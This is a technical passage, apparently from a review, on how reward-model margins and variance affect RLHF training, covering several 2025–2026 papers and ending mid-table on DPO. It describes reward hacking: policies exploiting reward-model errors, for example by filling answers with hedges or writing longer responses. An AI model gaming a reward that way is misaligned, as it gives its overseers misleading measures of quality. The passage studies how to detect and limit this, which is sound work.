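The reward variance is therefore half the average squared on-policy margin. For example, suppose a policy produces four responses equally often, with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The mean is 1 and the variance is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4, or 0.5. The squared gap between two independent samples is 0 with probability 3/8, 1 with probability 1/2, and 4 with probability 1/8. The average squared gap is therefore 1, and half of that is 0.5, the same as the variance.

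Reward variance contains no information about which response is better, because squaring removes the sign of each gap. Flipping the sign of every score would reverse all the rankings but leave the variance unchanged.

### Why narrow margins slow training

A policy gradient algorithm makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. Each adjustment is proportional to the score's distance from the average, so the adjustments almost vanish when all the likely responses have nearly the same score.

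*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* turns this into a theorem. Suppose training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, and let V be the initial policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is then at least

(constant) / V^(1/3).

The constant depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The limit applies to both the gold reward and the proxy, because a policy that has hardly changed cannot have improved much on either.

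Earlier work proved that low reward variance makes the gradient small, but did not rule out the gradient growing quickly once training started. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient stays small for a long time and the weights remain close to their initial values.

Reducing the variance V by a factor of 8 doubles the minimum training time, and reducing it by a factor of 1,000 multiplies that minimum by 10. This is a lower limit, so high variance does not guarantee fast training. The limit is also loose, because its constant includes division by eight times the square of the maximum response length, which is about two million for 512 tokens. The theorem explains why low variance slows training, but it can't predict how long a real run will take.

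### How a perfectly accurate model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that gives three likely responses scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 may rank them perfectly, but a policy would learn very little from it.

The paper proves an extreme version for simplified policies in which training can adjust each response's probability separately. For any such policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the gold reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with a very inaccurate one can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model gives a score of 1 to one good response and low scores to all the others, which it ranks in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, it would rank at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, but the policy would still improve quickly if it already produced the good response fairly often.

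The inaccurate model succeeds only because the response it scores highest happens to be good. If that response were bad, the same wide margins would push the policy toward it just as quickly.

For best-of-n sampling, by contrast, the paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however narrow its margins.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model scores one particular proof 1 and everything else −1. Margins are wide for a policy that writes this proof a third of the time, but almost zero on average for one that almost never writes it. The paper concludes that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

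### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, against several reward models. ArmoRM, a public reward model, supplied the gold reward and labeled the comparisons used to train five proxies. These proxies differed in how many of their training prompts came with responses from the initial policy rather than from UltraFeedback. A sixth proxy was ArmoRM itself with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserved every ranking but removed most of the separation between scores.

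The team put the models' scores on a common scale before comparing variances. It sampled 10 responses to each of 500 prompts, then subtracted each model's mean score over all 5,000 responses and divided by the standard deviation, which gave each model's scores a total variance of about 1. The reward variances below are therefore roughly the share of that variance due to differences between responses to the same prompt, which makes them a normalized margin statistic.

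| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The training algorithm sampled two responses per prompt and compared their scores. Apart from the KL penalty, this on-policy margin determined how much each prompt contributed to the update.

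Training on the compressed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself, whose variance was only 0.256. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.982 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.834 with the gain in gold reward. The average of reward variance and accuracy correlated at 0.940 with the gain in gold reward.

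With six reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the link between variance and gold reward is barely significant. Among the five trained proxies, variance and on-policy accuracy also rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Only the compressed model had low variance and high accuracy. In the paper's other experiments, all with the smaller Pythia-1B, the link with gold reward was much weaker.

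| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | Variance plus accuracy, and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.286 |

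Reward variance predicted proxy gains fairly well throughout, but without accuracy it predicted gold gains poorly. In the last experiment, the trained reward models all had similar variances, so there was less variation to predict from.

The run with a different normalization divided each model's scores by the square root of that model's average reward variance, so all the models started with the same average variance. The theorem's minimum time is then the same for all of them, but the original variances still had a correlation of 0.936 with the proxy gain. Something that accompanies high variance must therefore explain part of the effect. It may be how evenly a model spreads its margins over prompts, since the compressed model gave almost no signal on half the prompts.

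### Speed is different from resistance

These correlations describe one epoch, which in this setup covered only half the prompts. In longer runs, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the proxies than under direct training on the gold reward, and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually needed less KL divergence to reach a given gold reward. The compressed model raised the gold reward slowly, but its policy had moved much less by the time it reached the same gold reward.

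The narrow-margin model did better than the wide-margin proxies when measured against KL divergence instead of training time. This result is partly built into the design, because the narrow-margin (compressed) model ranks responses exactly as the gold model does. But it shows that wide on-policy margins are not necessary for resistance.

A test of four public reward models shows that they are not sufficient either. These are the results for Pythia-2.8B after two epochs, with all scores normalized:

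| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.419 | 72.0% | 0.331 | 0.140 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.518 | 73.5% | 0.288 | 0.167 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.527 | 74.1% | 0.384 | 0.131 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.540 | 64.3% | 0.583 | 0.094 |

RM-Gemma-2B produced twice the proxy gain of GRM-Llama-3.2-3B but little more than half the gold gain. It had the highest reward variance and the largest proxy gain with all six initial policies in this set of experiments. It never had the largest gold gain, and with four of the policies it had the smallest, although some of the differences were slight.

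Steep gradients may be a bad sign later in training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derived a connection between a reward model's accuracy and the flatness of the solution that training reaches, and found that gradient size correlated with reward accuracy during training. Penalizing large gradients kept policies in flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate, and improved their win rates. Wide margins help a policy leave its starting point, but a policy that settles where small changes still have large effects on the reward may be exploiting the reward model's errors.

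### When a margin reflects no difference in quality

Some on-policy margins separate equally good responses. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that reward variance helps training when it reflects differences in quality, but among equally good responses it gives the policy something irrelevant to optimize.

They call a reward model oversensitive when it gives different scores to equally good responses. Oversensitivity is the probability that the scores of two equally good responses differ by more than a tolerance ε. Specificity is 1 minus this probability. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal responses scores higher by more than ε.

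One prompt was to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, which has several correct answers. The public reward model Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both won titles there that year. Jack Sock, who did not, scored −18.8. The two correct answers were 18 points apart, while the wrong answer scored 0.5 points higher than Farah.

A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still be oversensitive. Suppose quality comes in whole levels, each level adds s points to the score, and irrelevant features shift the score by an amount drawn uniformly from −s/2 to s/2. A better response then always scores higher, but the scores of equally good responses differ by more than s/10 in 81% of pairs.

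This model suggests one reason why hacking tends to appear late. Suppose responses are either good or bad. When half of a policy's responses are good, quality contributes s²/4 to the reward variance and the irrelevant features contribute s²/12, so the irrelevant features account for a quarter of the variance. When 95% of responses are good, quality contributes only 0.0475s², and the irrelevant features' share rises to 64%, even though the reward model has not changed.

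### Putting scores into bins

Viswanathan and colleagues' remedy is to group responses with similar scores and treat each group as a tie. They score each response four times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units each time, and use the variation to estimate the score's uncertainty. They then calculate the probability that two responses' true scores lie within a chosen distance Δ of each other. Responses go into the same group only if this probability is high enough for every pair. The groups are assigned consecutive whole numbers as rewards.

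For example, three scores might be 3, −1 and −16, each with an uncertainty of 3 points. The paper's settings for Skywork V1 are a Δ of 10 and a minimum probability of 0.8. The probability that the top two scores are within 10 points of each other is 0.92, so they share a group. For −1 and −16 it is only 0.12, so they are in different groups. The raw margins of 4 and 15 therefore become 0 and 1.

The test used the section of RewardBench 2 that has several correct answers per question, with a tolerance of 10% of each prompt's score spread.

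| Reward model | Specificity, raw / binned | Discriminative ability, raw / binned | Benchmark's own score, raw / binned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% / 52.5% | 99.2% / 97.4% | 80.2 / 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% / 50.4% | 98.1% / 96.0% | 71.4 / 56.7 |
| GRM | 41.4% / 78.5% | 97.0% / 82.6% | 67.7 / 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% / 56.0% | 93.3% / 85.4% | 49.4 / 43.7 |

Binning improved specificity for all four models, but it also erased some real differences, especially for GRM. The benchmark's score fell every time, partly because it counts a tie between a correct and an incorrect answer as a failure. ArmoRM, the gold model in the Pythia experiment, had the lowest raw specificity, so some of the variance in that gold reward was probably spurious too.

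A controlled experiment then tested whether policies exploit such differences. Most of the reward models' training pairs contrasted a response that followed instructions with one that did not. In the rest, both responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". When hedging pairs made up 20% of the data, policies trained on raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as they filled their answers with hedges. Binning limited the hedging and preserved most of the improvement.

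The team also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four public reward models, two KL penalties and three random seeds. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Across three tests of instruction following and mathematics, binned rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the other 14 showed no significant difference.

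That is encouraging, but one standard deviation over three seeds is a lenient test, and one of the 14 includes a failed run. With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, accuracy on a set of competition problems averaged 51.6% with raw scores and 33.4% with binned ones, but the binned results varied so much that the difference did not count as significant. With ArmoRM, binning raised accuracy on the same problems from about 20% to between 38% and 45%, but the model was still worse than before training, when it scored 47.2%. Viswanathan and colleagues also warn that binning could slow learning, as the theorem about low variance would suggest.

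### Margins that a small error could reverse

An on-policy margin can also be unreliable because it depends heavily on the reward model's exact weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) measures this dependence for each response. It starts with the response's advantage, which is its score minus the average score of its group. An advantage with the wrong sign moves the policy in the wrong direction.

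Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. If the weights change by a small amount, the advantage changes by at most that amount times the distance between the response's embedding and the group's average embedding. The smallest change in the weights that could reverse the sign is therefore

(size of the advantage) / (distance from the group's average embedding).

Two responses might both score 1 point above average, one at a distance of 2 and the other at a distance of 10. The weights must change by 0.5 to reverse the sign for the first, but by only 0.1 for the second. The ratio of score difference to distance is a normalized margin much like those in margin theory, except that it applies to the policy's current responses.

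In summarization tests, the advantage signs under the reward model and the gold model agreed more often for responses with larger ratios. Ono and colleagues then reduced the influence of responses with small ratios during training and reversed the update for the most fragile ones. With a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the final win rate against human-written summaries was 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for the standard algorithm. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate did not improve, at 66.0% compared with 66.9% for the standard algorithm. When the KL penalty was very small, the gold reward collapsed under both methods. The normalized margin helps identify doubtful updates, but it cannot detect robust errors in the reward model.

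### Limiting what a wide margin can earn

A simpler approach limits how much reward a wide margin can bring without changing the ranking. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call their version Preference As Reward in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. For each prompt, they take a reference response from the initial policy and subtract its score from the new response's score. The policy's reward is the logistic function of this margin, which is the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge would prefer the new response.

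Increasing the margin from 0 to 1 raises this bounded reward by 0.23, while going from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. The policy therefore still has a strong incentive to improve on ordinary responses, but almost none to raise an already high score. Bounding the reward also removes the danger from heavy-tailed errors, since inflating the scores of 1% of responses by any amount adds at most 0.01 to the average.

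Bounding the reward also makes the KL penalty more effective. The initial policy has an average reward of 0.5 against its own responses, and no policy can exceed 1. With a penalty coefficient of β, the best policy is therefore at most 0.5/β nats from the initial policy (5 nats when β = 0.1), whereas there is no such limit with unbounded scores.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on Gemma2-2B with PPO, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Under ordinary PPO and several other methods, quality began to fall once the proxy reward reached about 6. The reward model's predicted win rates matched the judge's fairly well up to 0.8, or a margin of about 1.4 over the reference. Beyond that, the judge's win rate dropped. In these runs, wide margins over the initial policy were a sign of hacking.

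After one epoch, the policy trained with Preference As Reward won 70.8% of comparisons with the initial policy on a benchmark that adjusts for length, while the one trained with ordinary PPO won 0.1%. But in a comparison of each method's best checkpoint, ordinary PPO scored 70.5% and Preference As Reward 69.4%. Bounding the reward kept quality near its peak for longer, including through a second epoch, but did not raise the peak. Fu and colleagues expect hacking to appear eventually if training continues.

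Part of this benefit may come from more stable training. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make that harder. GRPO has no critic, and the team saw no reward hacking when they used it with the original scores. The critic's difficulty with large rewards may therefore have contributed to the collapse under PPO, along with the reward model's mistakes.

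## Does training a reward model for larger margins make it more robust?

Developers can widen a reward model's margins by changing its training loss. This usually makes the reward model slightly more accurate on held-out comparisons. There is much less evidence that it delays overoptimization, and one loss that widens margins made reward models worse at ranking unfamiliar responses.

### Adding a margin term

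The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for a pair with raw margin m is log(1 + e^−m). The Llama 2 team subtracted an extra amount a from the raw margin, which gives

log(1 + e^−(m − a)).

The amount depended on how the annotator rated the pair. In the larger of two settings, it was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or unsure. The smaller setting used a third of each amount.

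Training pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to the slope of the loss, 1/(1 + e^(m − a)). For a pair that already has a margin of 1, the strength is 0.27 under the ordinary loss (a = 0) and 0.88 when a is 3. Raising a therefore makes training keep widening the margins of clear pairs, which would otherwise mostly stay the same.

The team compared accuracy on its own helpfulness test set:

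| Annotator's rating | No margin term | Smaller term | Larger term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The overall gain was about half a point, and most of it came from pairs that annotators found easy to separate. The margin term also split the reward model's scores into a high cluster and a low one, and a larger term made the split sharper. The team warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the scores and suggested more work on calibration.

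The Llama 2 team optimized policies with best-of-n selection and PPO, and saw no sign that its reward models' scores were diverging from those of a second, more general reward model. But it also collected new comparisons every week from its latest policies, which would help any reward model stay accurate as the policies changed. The team compared reward models trained with and without the margin term only on accuracy and the distribution of scores, so its results can't show whether the term affected resistance to overoptimization. Meta later dropped the term but still removed pairs with similar responses from the training data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

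### What the term does to the scores

A margin term makes the best-fitting raw margin too large. If 73% of people prefer response A in a pair, the correct margin is about 1. But if every label on the pair has the same margin term a, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 1.6 when a is 1, and 3.5 when a is 3. A margin of 3.5 would mean that 97% of people prefer A. More data does not correct this error, because it comes from the loss. The term exaggerates only existing preferences, since the best-fitting margin is still zero for pairs that split people evenly.

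Training a reward model for larger margins widens them even when the model has learned nothing more about the responses, so its raw margins are not comparable with those from an ordinary reward model.

Some developers multiply the loss by the strength of the preference instead of subtracting from the margin. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests a version with weights of 10, 3 and 1, and also calls it a loss "with margin". If all the labels on a pair have the same weight, the best-fitting margin stays at the correct log-odds, and the weights only determine how much each pair influences training.

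When a pair's reward margin m is much larger than the margin term a, adding the term multiplies the pair's loss by approximately e^a, which is similar to giving the pair more weight. Setting a to 3, for example, is like counting each such pair about 20 times. Some of the benefit of margin terms may therefore come from the extra weight on clear, reliable labels.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes both approaches for having no model of how people choose a rating such as "slightly better", which makes the amounts arbitrary. It recommends ordinal regression, a statistical method for ranked categories that learns the boundaries between ratings from the data.

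### Margins without human ratings

Most preference datasets record only which response won, so Qin and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how strong the preferences were in part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They then trained a reward model with the same kind of loss as Llama 2. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had rated, and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the full test set.

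They were motivated partly by seeing ordinary reward models give most pairs margins near zero, while GPT-4's ratings were well spread out. They took the small margins as a lack of confidence that training should fix, but low confidence is appropriate for a reward model that is right only 61% of the time. If it were equally sure about every pair, the margin matching that accuracy would be 0.44.

They also designed a method that needs no ratings. It sets the extra amount a to the average margin of the training batch, but only for pairs whose margins are below that average. Accuracy improved in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets, but the gains were usually small. The median was about 0.7 percentage points, and the largest was 6.3, for the smallest model.

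The method's effect on the margins depends on whether the developer treats the batch average as a fixed number when computing each update, which the published formula doesn't specify. If the average isn't fixed, training could lower the loss on a below-average pair by shrinking the other pairs' margins, which would lower the average.

Qin and colleagues optimized against their reward models using best-of-n with up to 256 samples, or about 4.5 nats. GPT-4 and a larger reward model judged the results on 500 prompts. With the smaller of two policies, the win rate peaked at n = 64 for the 410-million-parameter reward model and at n = 8 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one, then leveled off or fell slightly. This is a reasonable way to measure resistance, but the paper compares reward models of different sizes and describes no comparison between models trained with and without the margin method.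 With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the exact peaks are uncertain.

### Margins that adapt to each pair

Several methods from 2025 set a different extra margin for each pair. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest margins to pairs that are hard for the reward model. It assigns a difficulty value to every combination of a preferred and a rejected response in the batch. The value is high when the two responses have similar embeddings and similar reward scores. An algorithm called optimal transport then matches preferred responses with rejected ones, allowing partial matches, so that the total difficulty is as low as possible. Each pair's margin is its contribution to that total.

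For example, if similarity and score gap count equally, two responses with a similarity of 0.95 and identical scores have a cost of 0.73, while two with a similarity of 0.3 and a score gap of 3 have a cost of 0.17. Training therefore concentrates on the first pair, which is harder.

Li and colleagues report higher accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and better-aligned language models after reinforcement learning. The better alignment is encouraging, but it could come from a more accurate reward model as easily as from one more resistant to overoptimization.

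*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models for role-playing chatbots. It uses an extra margin that is large when the reward model's underlying language model assigns a much higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one. It also adds a small term to the loss to keep the underlying model good at writing dialogue.

The gains were much larger than in the other studies. For judging whether a reply fitted what the character should know, average accuracy rose from 56.5% to 65.0% with the adaptive margin alone, and to 68.6% with the dialogue term added. For judging how engaging the reply was, it rose from 55.1% to 61.5% and then 66.4%. But the ordinary reward model was a weak baseline. It had been trained on fewer than 5,000 comparisons per quality and scored only 51% and 52% on characters it had not seen, barely better than guessing. Fang and colleagues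 then used the reward model to choose training pairs for direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy could not search for responses that the reward model overrates.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which annotators judge which of two preferences is stronger. If A beats B by more than C beats D, the current margin between C and D becomes the extra amount a for the pair A and B. Chittepu and colleagues hold that amount fixed during each update, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by reversing the order of C and D. When they tested the method with direct preference optimization, the way of choosing comparisons that gave the highest accuracy did not give the best responses. They suggest that improving accuracy on weak preferences can reduce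 it on strong ones, which matter more for response quality.

These methods differ in which pairs they give the widest margins. The Llama 2 team and Chittepu and colleagues put the largest margins on clear preferences. Li and colleagues put them on pairs that are hard to tell apart, where people are also most likely to disagree and the correct margin is therefore small. All three teams report better accuracy. Because the two approaches are opposites, the gains more likely come from changing how much each pair influences training than from margins that are closer to the truth. If so, there is probably more than one useful way to change that influence.

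### How the Bradley-Terry loss enlarges margins

The main case against larger margins comes from Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They argue that the ordinary loss already pushes margins too far. (They call the result "over-optimization", but they mean poor generalization: the reward model keeps improving on familiar data while it stagnates or gets worse on new prompts and responses.)

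Their argument starts from the weights in the reward model's last layer, or head, which turn an embedding into a score. The raw margin is the product of three numbers:

margin = (length of the head's weights) × (distance between the two embeddings) × (cosine of the angle between the head and the line joining the embeddings).

If the head has length 1, the embeddings are 2 apart and the cosine is 0.5, the margin is 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1. The margin doubles if the distance between the embeddings grows to 4, or if the line between them turns to point along the head, which raises the cosine to 1.

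Hong and colleagues found that the head's length stayed close to its starting value of 1 throughout training. The update to the head is proportional to the distance between the embeddings times the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong answer. Early in training the embeddings are close together, and later the probability of the wrong answer is small, so the head never changes much. The cosine cannot exceed 1, so large margins have to come from the distance, which has no upper limit. Each update moves the preferred response's embedding along the head and the rejected one's the opposite way. In their experiments the average distance grew steadily, and some pairs ended up much farther apart than most.

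The loss sets no limit on this growth if the reward model can rank every training pair correctly. Doubling all the scores would then double every margin and lower every loss, so no finite set of scores minimizes the loss. This is a well-known property of logistic loss on separable data, meaning data that some model in the class can classify perfectly. The growth slows because the gradient on a pair with margin m shrinks roughly like e^−m, so each extra unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Conflicting labels normally prevent a perfect ranking, unless the network memorizes them.

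Unlimited growth in raw margins is not necessarily harmful. When a linear classifier is trained on fixed embeddings, its weights grow forever, but their direction approaches that of a support vector machine. This gives the widest possible normalized margin, which is a good outcome under margin theory. The result does not carry over directly to reward models, because their embeddings also change during training.

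The same point applies to the cause Hong and colleagues propose, excessive variation in the lengths of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding would quadruple the variance of their lengths but leave the ranking of responses unchanged. The growth damages the rankings only if it is uneven, with some responses' embeddings getting longer for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Comparing five losses

Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons labeled by ArmoRM, using responses from 17 language models. They then tested the reward models on new prompts, on responses from four other language models, and on both together. They compared five losses:

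- The plain loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.
- The boosted loss adds two terms that push preferred responses above zero and rejected ones below zero.
- The capped loss, known as hinge loss, stops pushing once a pair's margin reaches a set value.
- The normalized loss divides the margin by the square root of the sum of the two squared scores.
- The sum-to-zero loss adds a penalty when the scores in a batch do not average zero.

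The table shows how well each reward model's rankings agreed with ArmoRM's when both the prompts and the language models were new. The measure is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

| Loss | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.507 | 0.557 | 0.609 | 0.587 |
| Boosted | 0.494 | 0.520 | 0.585 | 0.556 |
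| Capped | 0.513 | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.569 |
| Normalized | 0.449 | 0.451 | 0.551 | 0.528 |
| Sum-to-zero | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.631 | 0.611 |

Boosting lowered the share of pairs ranked correctly by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points compared with the plain loss for all four models. The cap was slightly better than the plain loss for the two Llama models, made almost no difference for the smaller Qwen model, and was worse for the larger one. Sum-to-zero had the highest score in every column, although its lead on Qwen2.5-1.5B was less than 0.001.

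With the larger Qwen model and the plain loss, τ fell from 0.705 on new prompts to 0.587 when the responses also came from new language models, which means the reward model ranked 79% of pairs correctly instead of 85%. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models depend on familiar writing styles. Some of the drop may also come from the choice of language models. The original 17 ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker systems, while the four new ones were all small instruction-following models, so their responses were probably closer in quality and harder to rank. The sum-to-zero model dropped almost as much, from 0.720 to 0.611.

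The boosted loss provides the most direct evidence against larger margins, but it changes more than the margins. It compares each score with zero as well as with the other response's score. It therefore pushes the rejected response's score below zero even when both responses to an easy prompt are good, and the preferred response's score above zero even when both responses to a hard prompt are poor. This unhelpful pressure, rather than wide margins, could make a reward model worse. Boosting also reduced accuracy on familiar prompts and language models by between 0.5 and 1.0 points, so at least some of the damage is not specific to unfamiliar data.

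The normalized loss has a similar problem. Scores of 1 and −1 give a normalized margin of 1.41, the largest possible value. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the preference unchanged but lowers the normalized margin to 0.14. The loss therefore rewards scores that are symmetrical around zero. Margin theory instead divides by the size of the weights and embeddings, so the poor results here are not evidence against normalized margins as a measure of a trained reward model.

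### Does the best penalty limit margins at all?

Hong and colleagues explain the success of the sum-to-zero loss by saying that it restrains extreme scores and so limits the spread of the embeddings. The penalty they define does not do this. For a batch of B pairs, it is

λ × (average of all 2B scores)²,

where λ sets its strength. Write the two scores in a pair as s + m/2 and s − m/2, where s is their midpoint and m is the margin. They add up to 2s, so the margin cancels out. A batch in which every pair scores 1 and −1 has a penalty of zero, and so does one in which every pair scores 50 and −50. A reward model could also avoid the penalty by subtracting a constant from all its scores, which would not change any margin.

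The paper's account of how the penalty works relies on its gradient, which tells training how to adjust each embedding. For the penalty above, the gradient is

(λ/B) × (average score in the batch) × (the head's weights).

This gradient is the same for every response in the batch, so it shifts the preferred and rejected embeddings together without changing the distance between them. The gradient printed in the paper has each response's own score in place of the batch average. That is the gradient of a different penalty, the average of the squared scores, which would pull each score toward zero in proportion to its size.

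The difference greatly affects margins. Suppose a pair has a unanimous label and its two scores are symmetrical around zero. The margin would never stop growing under the penalty as defined, but under the squared-score penalty it would stop at about 5.8 when λ is 0.001 and at about 3.9 when λ is 0.01.

If the team trained with the penalty as defined, the better rankings are not evidence that limiting margins helps, because the penalty does not limit them. The penalty could still have some indirect effect, since all responses share the same network and changing their average score also changes other things in it. If the team used squared scores instead, the experiments support the claim that restraining margins makes reward models more robust, and the method is a standard penalty on large outputs under an unusual name. The team released its code, which should show which version it used.

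Hong and colleagues also show that, with their penalty, embedding lengths varied less and stayed more consistent on new data. We can't use this result to decide between the two versions. The head has no constant term, so a reward model can bring its average score to zero only by removing something the embeddings share. Removing it could make the embeddings shorter and more uniform in length without narrowing any margin.

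### Harder comparisons and reinforcement learning

For a more realistic test, the team trained eight-billion-parameter reward models on a public Skywork dataset and evaluated them on RM-Bench, a benchmark with pairs at three difficulty levels.

| Strength of penalty (λ) | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's own model) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
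| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs by about 8 points and lowered it on easy pairs by 6.5, so the overall score did not change. Skywork trained the model in the first row, which may differ in other ways, but the same trade-off appears among the three models that Hong and colleagues trained themselves. They argue that the trade is good because accuracy on hard pairs is the best predictor of how a policy will turn out. This pattern could happen if the penalty made the reward model rely less on a cue such as length or formatting, which points to the right answer in easy pairs and the wrong one in hard pairs.

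The team then ran reinforcement learning with two of the smaller reward models, both based on Qwen2.5-3B. One had been trained with the plain loss and the other with the sum-to-zero loss. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and ArmoRM supplied the gold reward. The proxy reward rose in both runs, but the gold reward stalled in the second half of training with the plain-loss model, while it kept rising with the sum-to-zero model.

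This experiment is closer to a test of resistance than anything in the studies that favor margin terms, and the result is what we would expect if the penalty made the reward model more resistant. But the gold reward under the plain model stalled rather than fell, so the experiment did not reach clear overoptimization. The sum-to-zero model was also more accurate from the start, which could explain the difference without margins playing a role. Both runs used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, which would have restrained one policy more than the other if the two models' scores differed in scale. Hong and colleagues did not test the boosted or capped losses in reinforcement learning, so there are no gold-reward curves for the reward models whose margins they deliberately raised or limited.

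The last experiment used the eight-billion-parameter reward models to train a policy of the same size as before. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 8.4% with Skywork's model and 9.0% with the sum-to-zero model. Its average response length was 2,180 with Skywork's model and 1,337 with the sum-to-zero model, compared with 2,247 before reinforcement learning. The win rates differ little, but the much shorter responses are consistent with the penalty having weakened a preference for long answers.

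## What do growing margins mean in direct preference optimization?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities act as the scores, so each pair still has a reward margin, and training software reports the average. That average can rise even as the policy's responses get worse.

### Where the implicit margin comes from

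The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π is the new policy, π_ref is the starting policy, known as the reference model, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this equation for the score:

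r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response, which makes it impractical to compute. But all responses to a prompt share the same Z, so it cancels out of the margin between a preferred response A and a rejected response B:

m = β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

DPO adjusts the policy to reduce the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on this margin, log(1 + e^−m). A response's implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), and m, the implicit margin, is a raw margin.

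The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every implicit margin is 0 at first and the loss is 0.69. Each update pushes the log-probability of A up and that of B down, in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the pair's margin. A pair with a margin of 3 gets about a tenth of the push of a pair with a margin of 0. The push never reaches zero, so margins can grow without limit if the policy can fit every label, as with any logistic loss.

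### How the preferred response can become less likely

The loss depends on the probabilities of A and B only through their ratio. It therefore falls even when both responses become less likely, provided that B falls faster. Here is a hypothetical run with β = 0.1:

| Stage | Log-probability of A | Log-probability of B | Implicit rewards of A and B | Implicit margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
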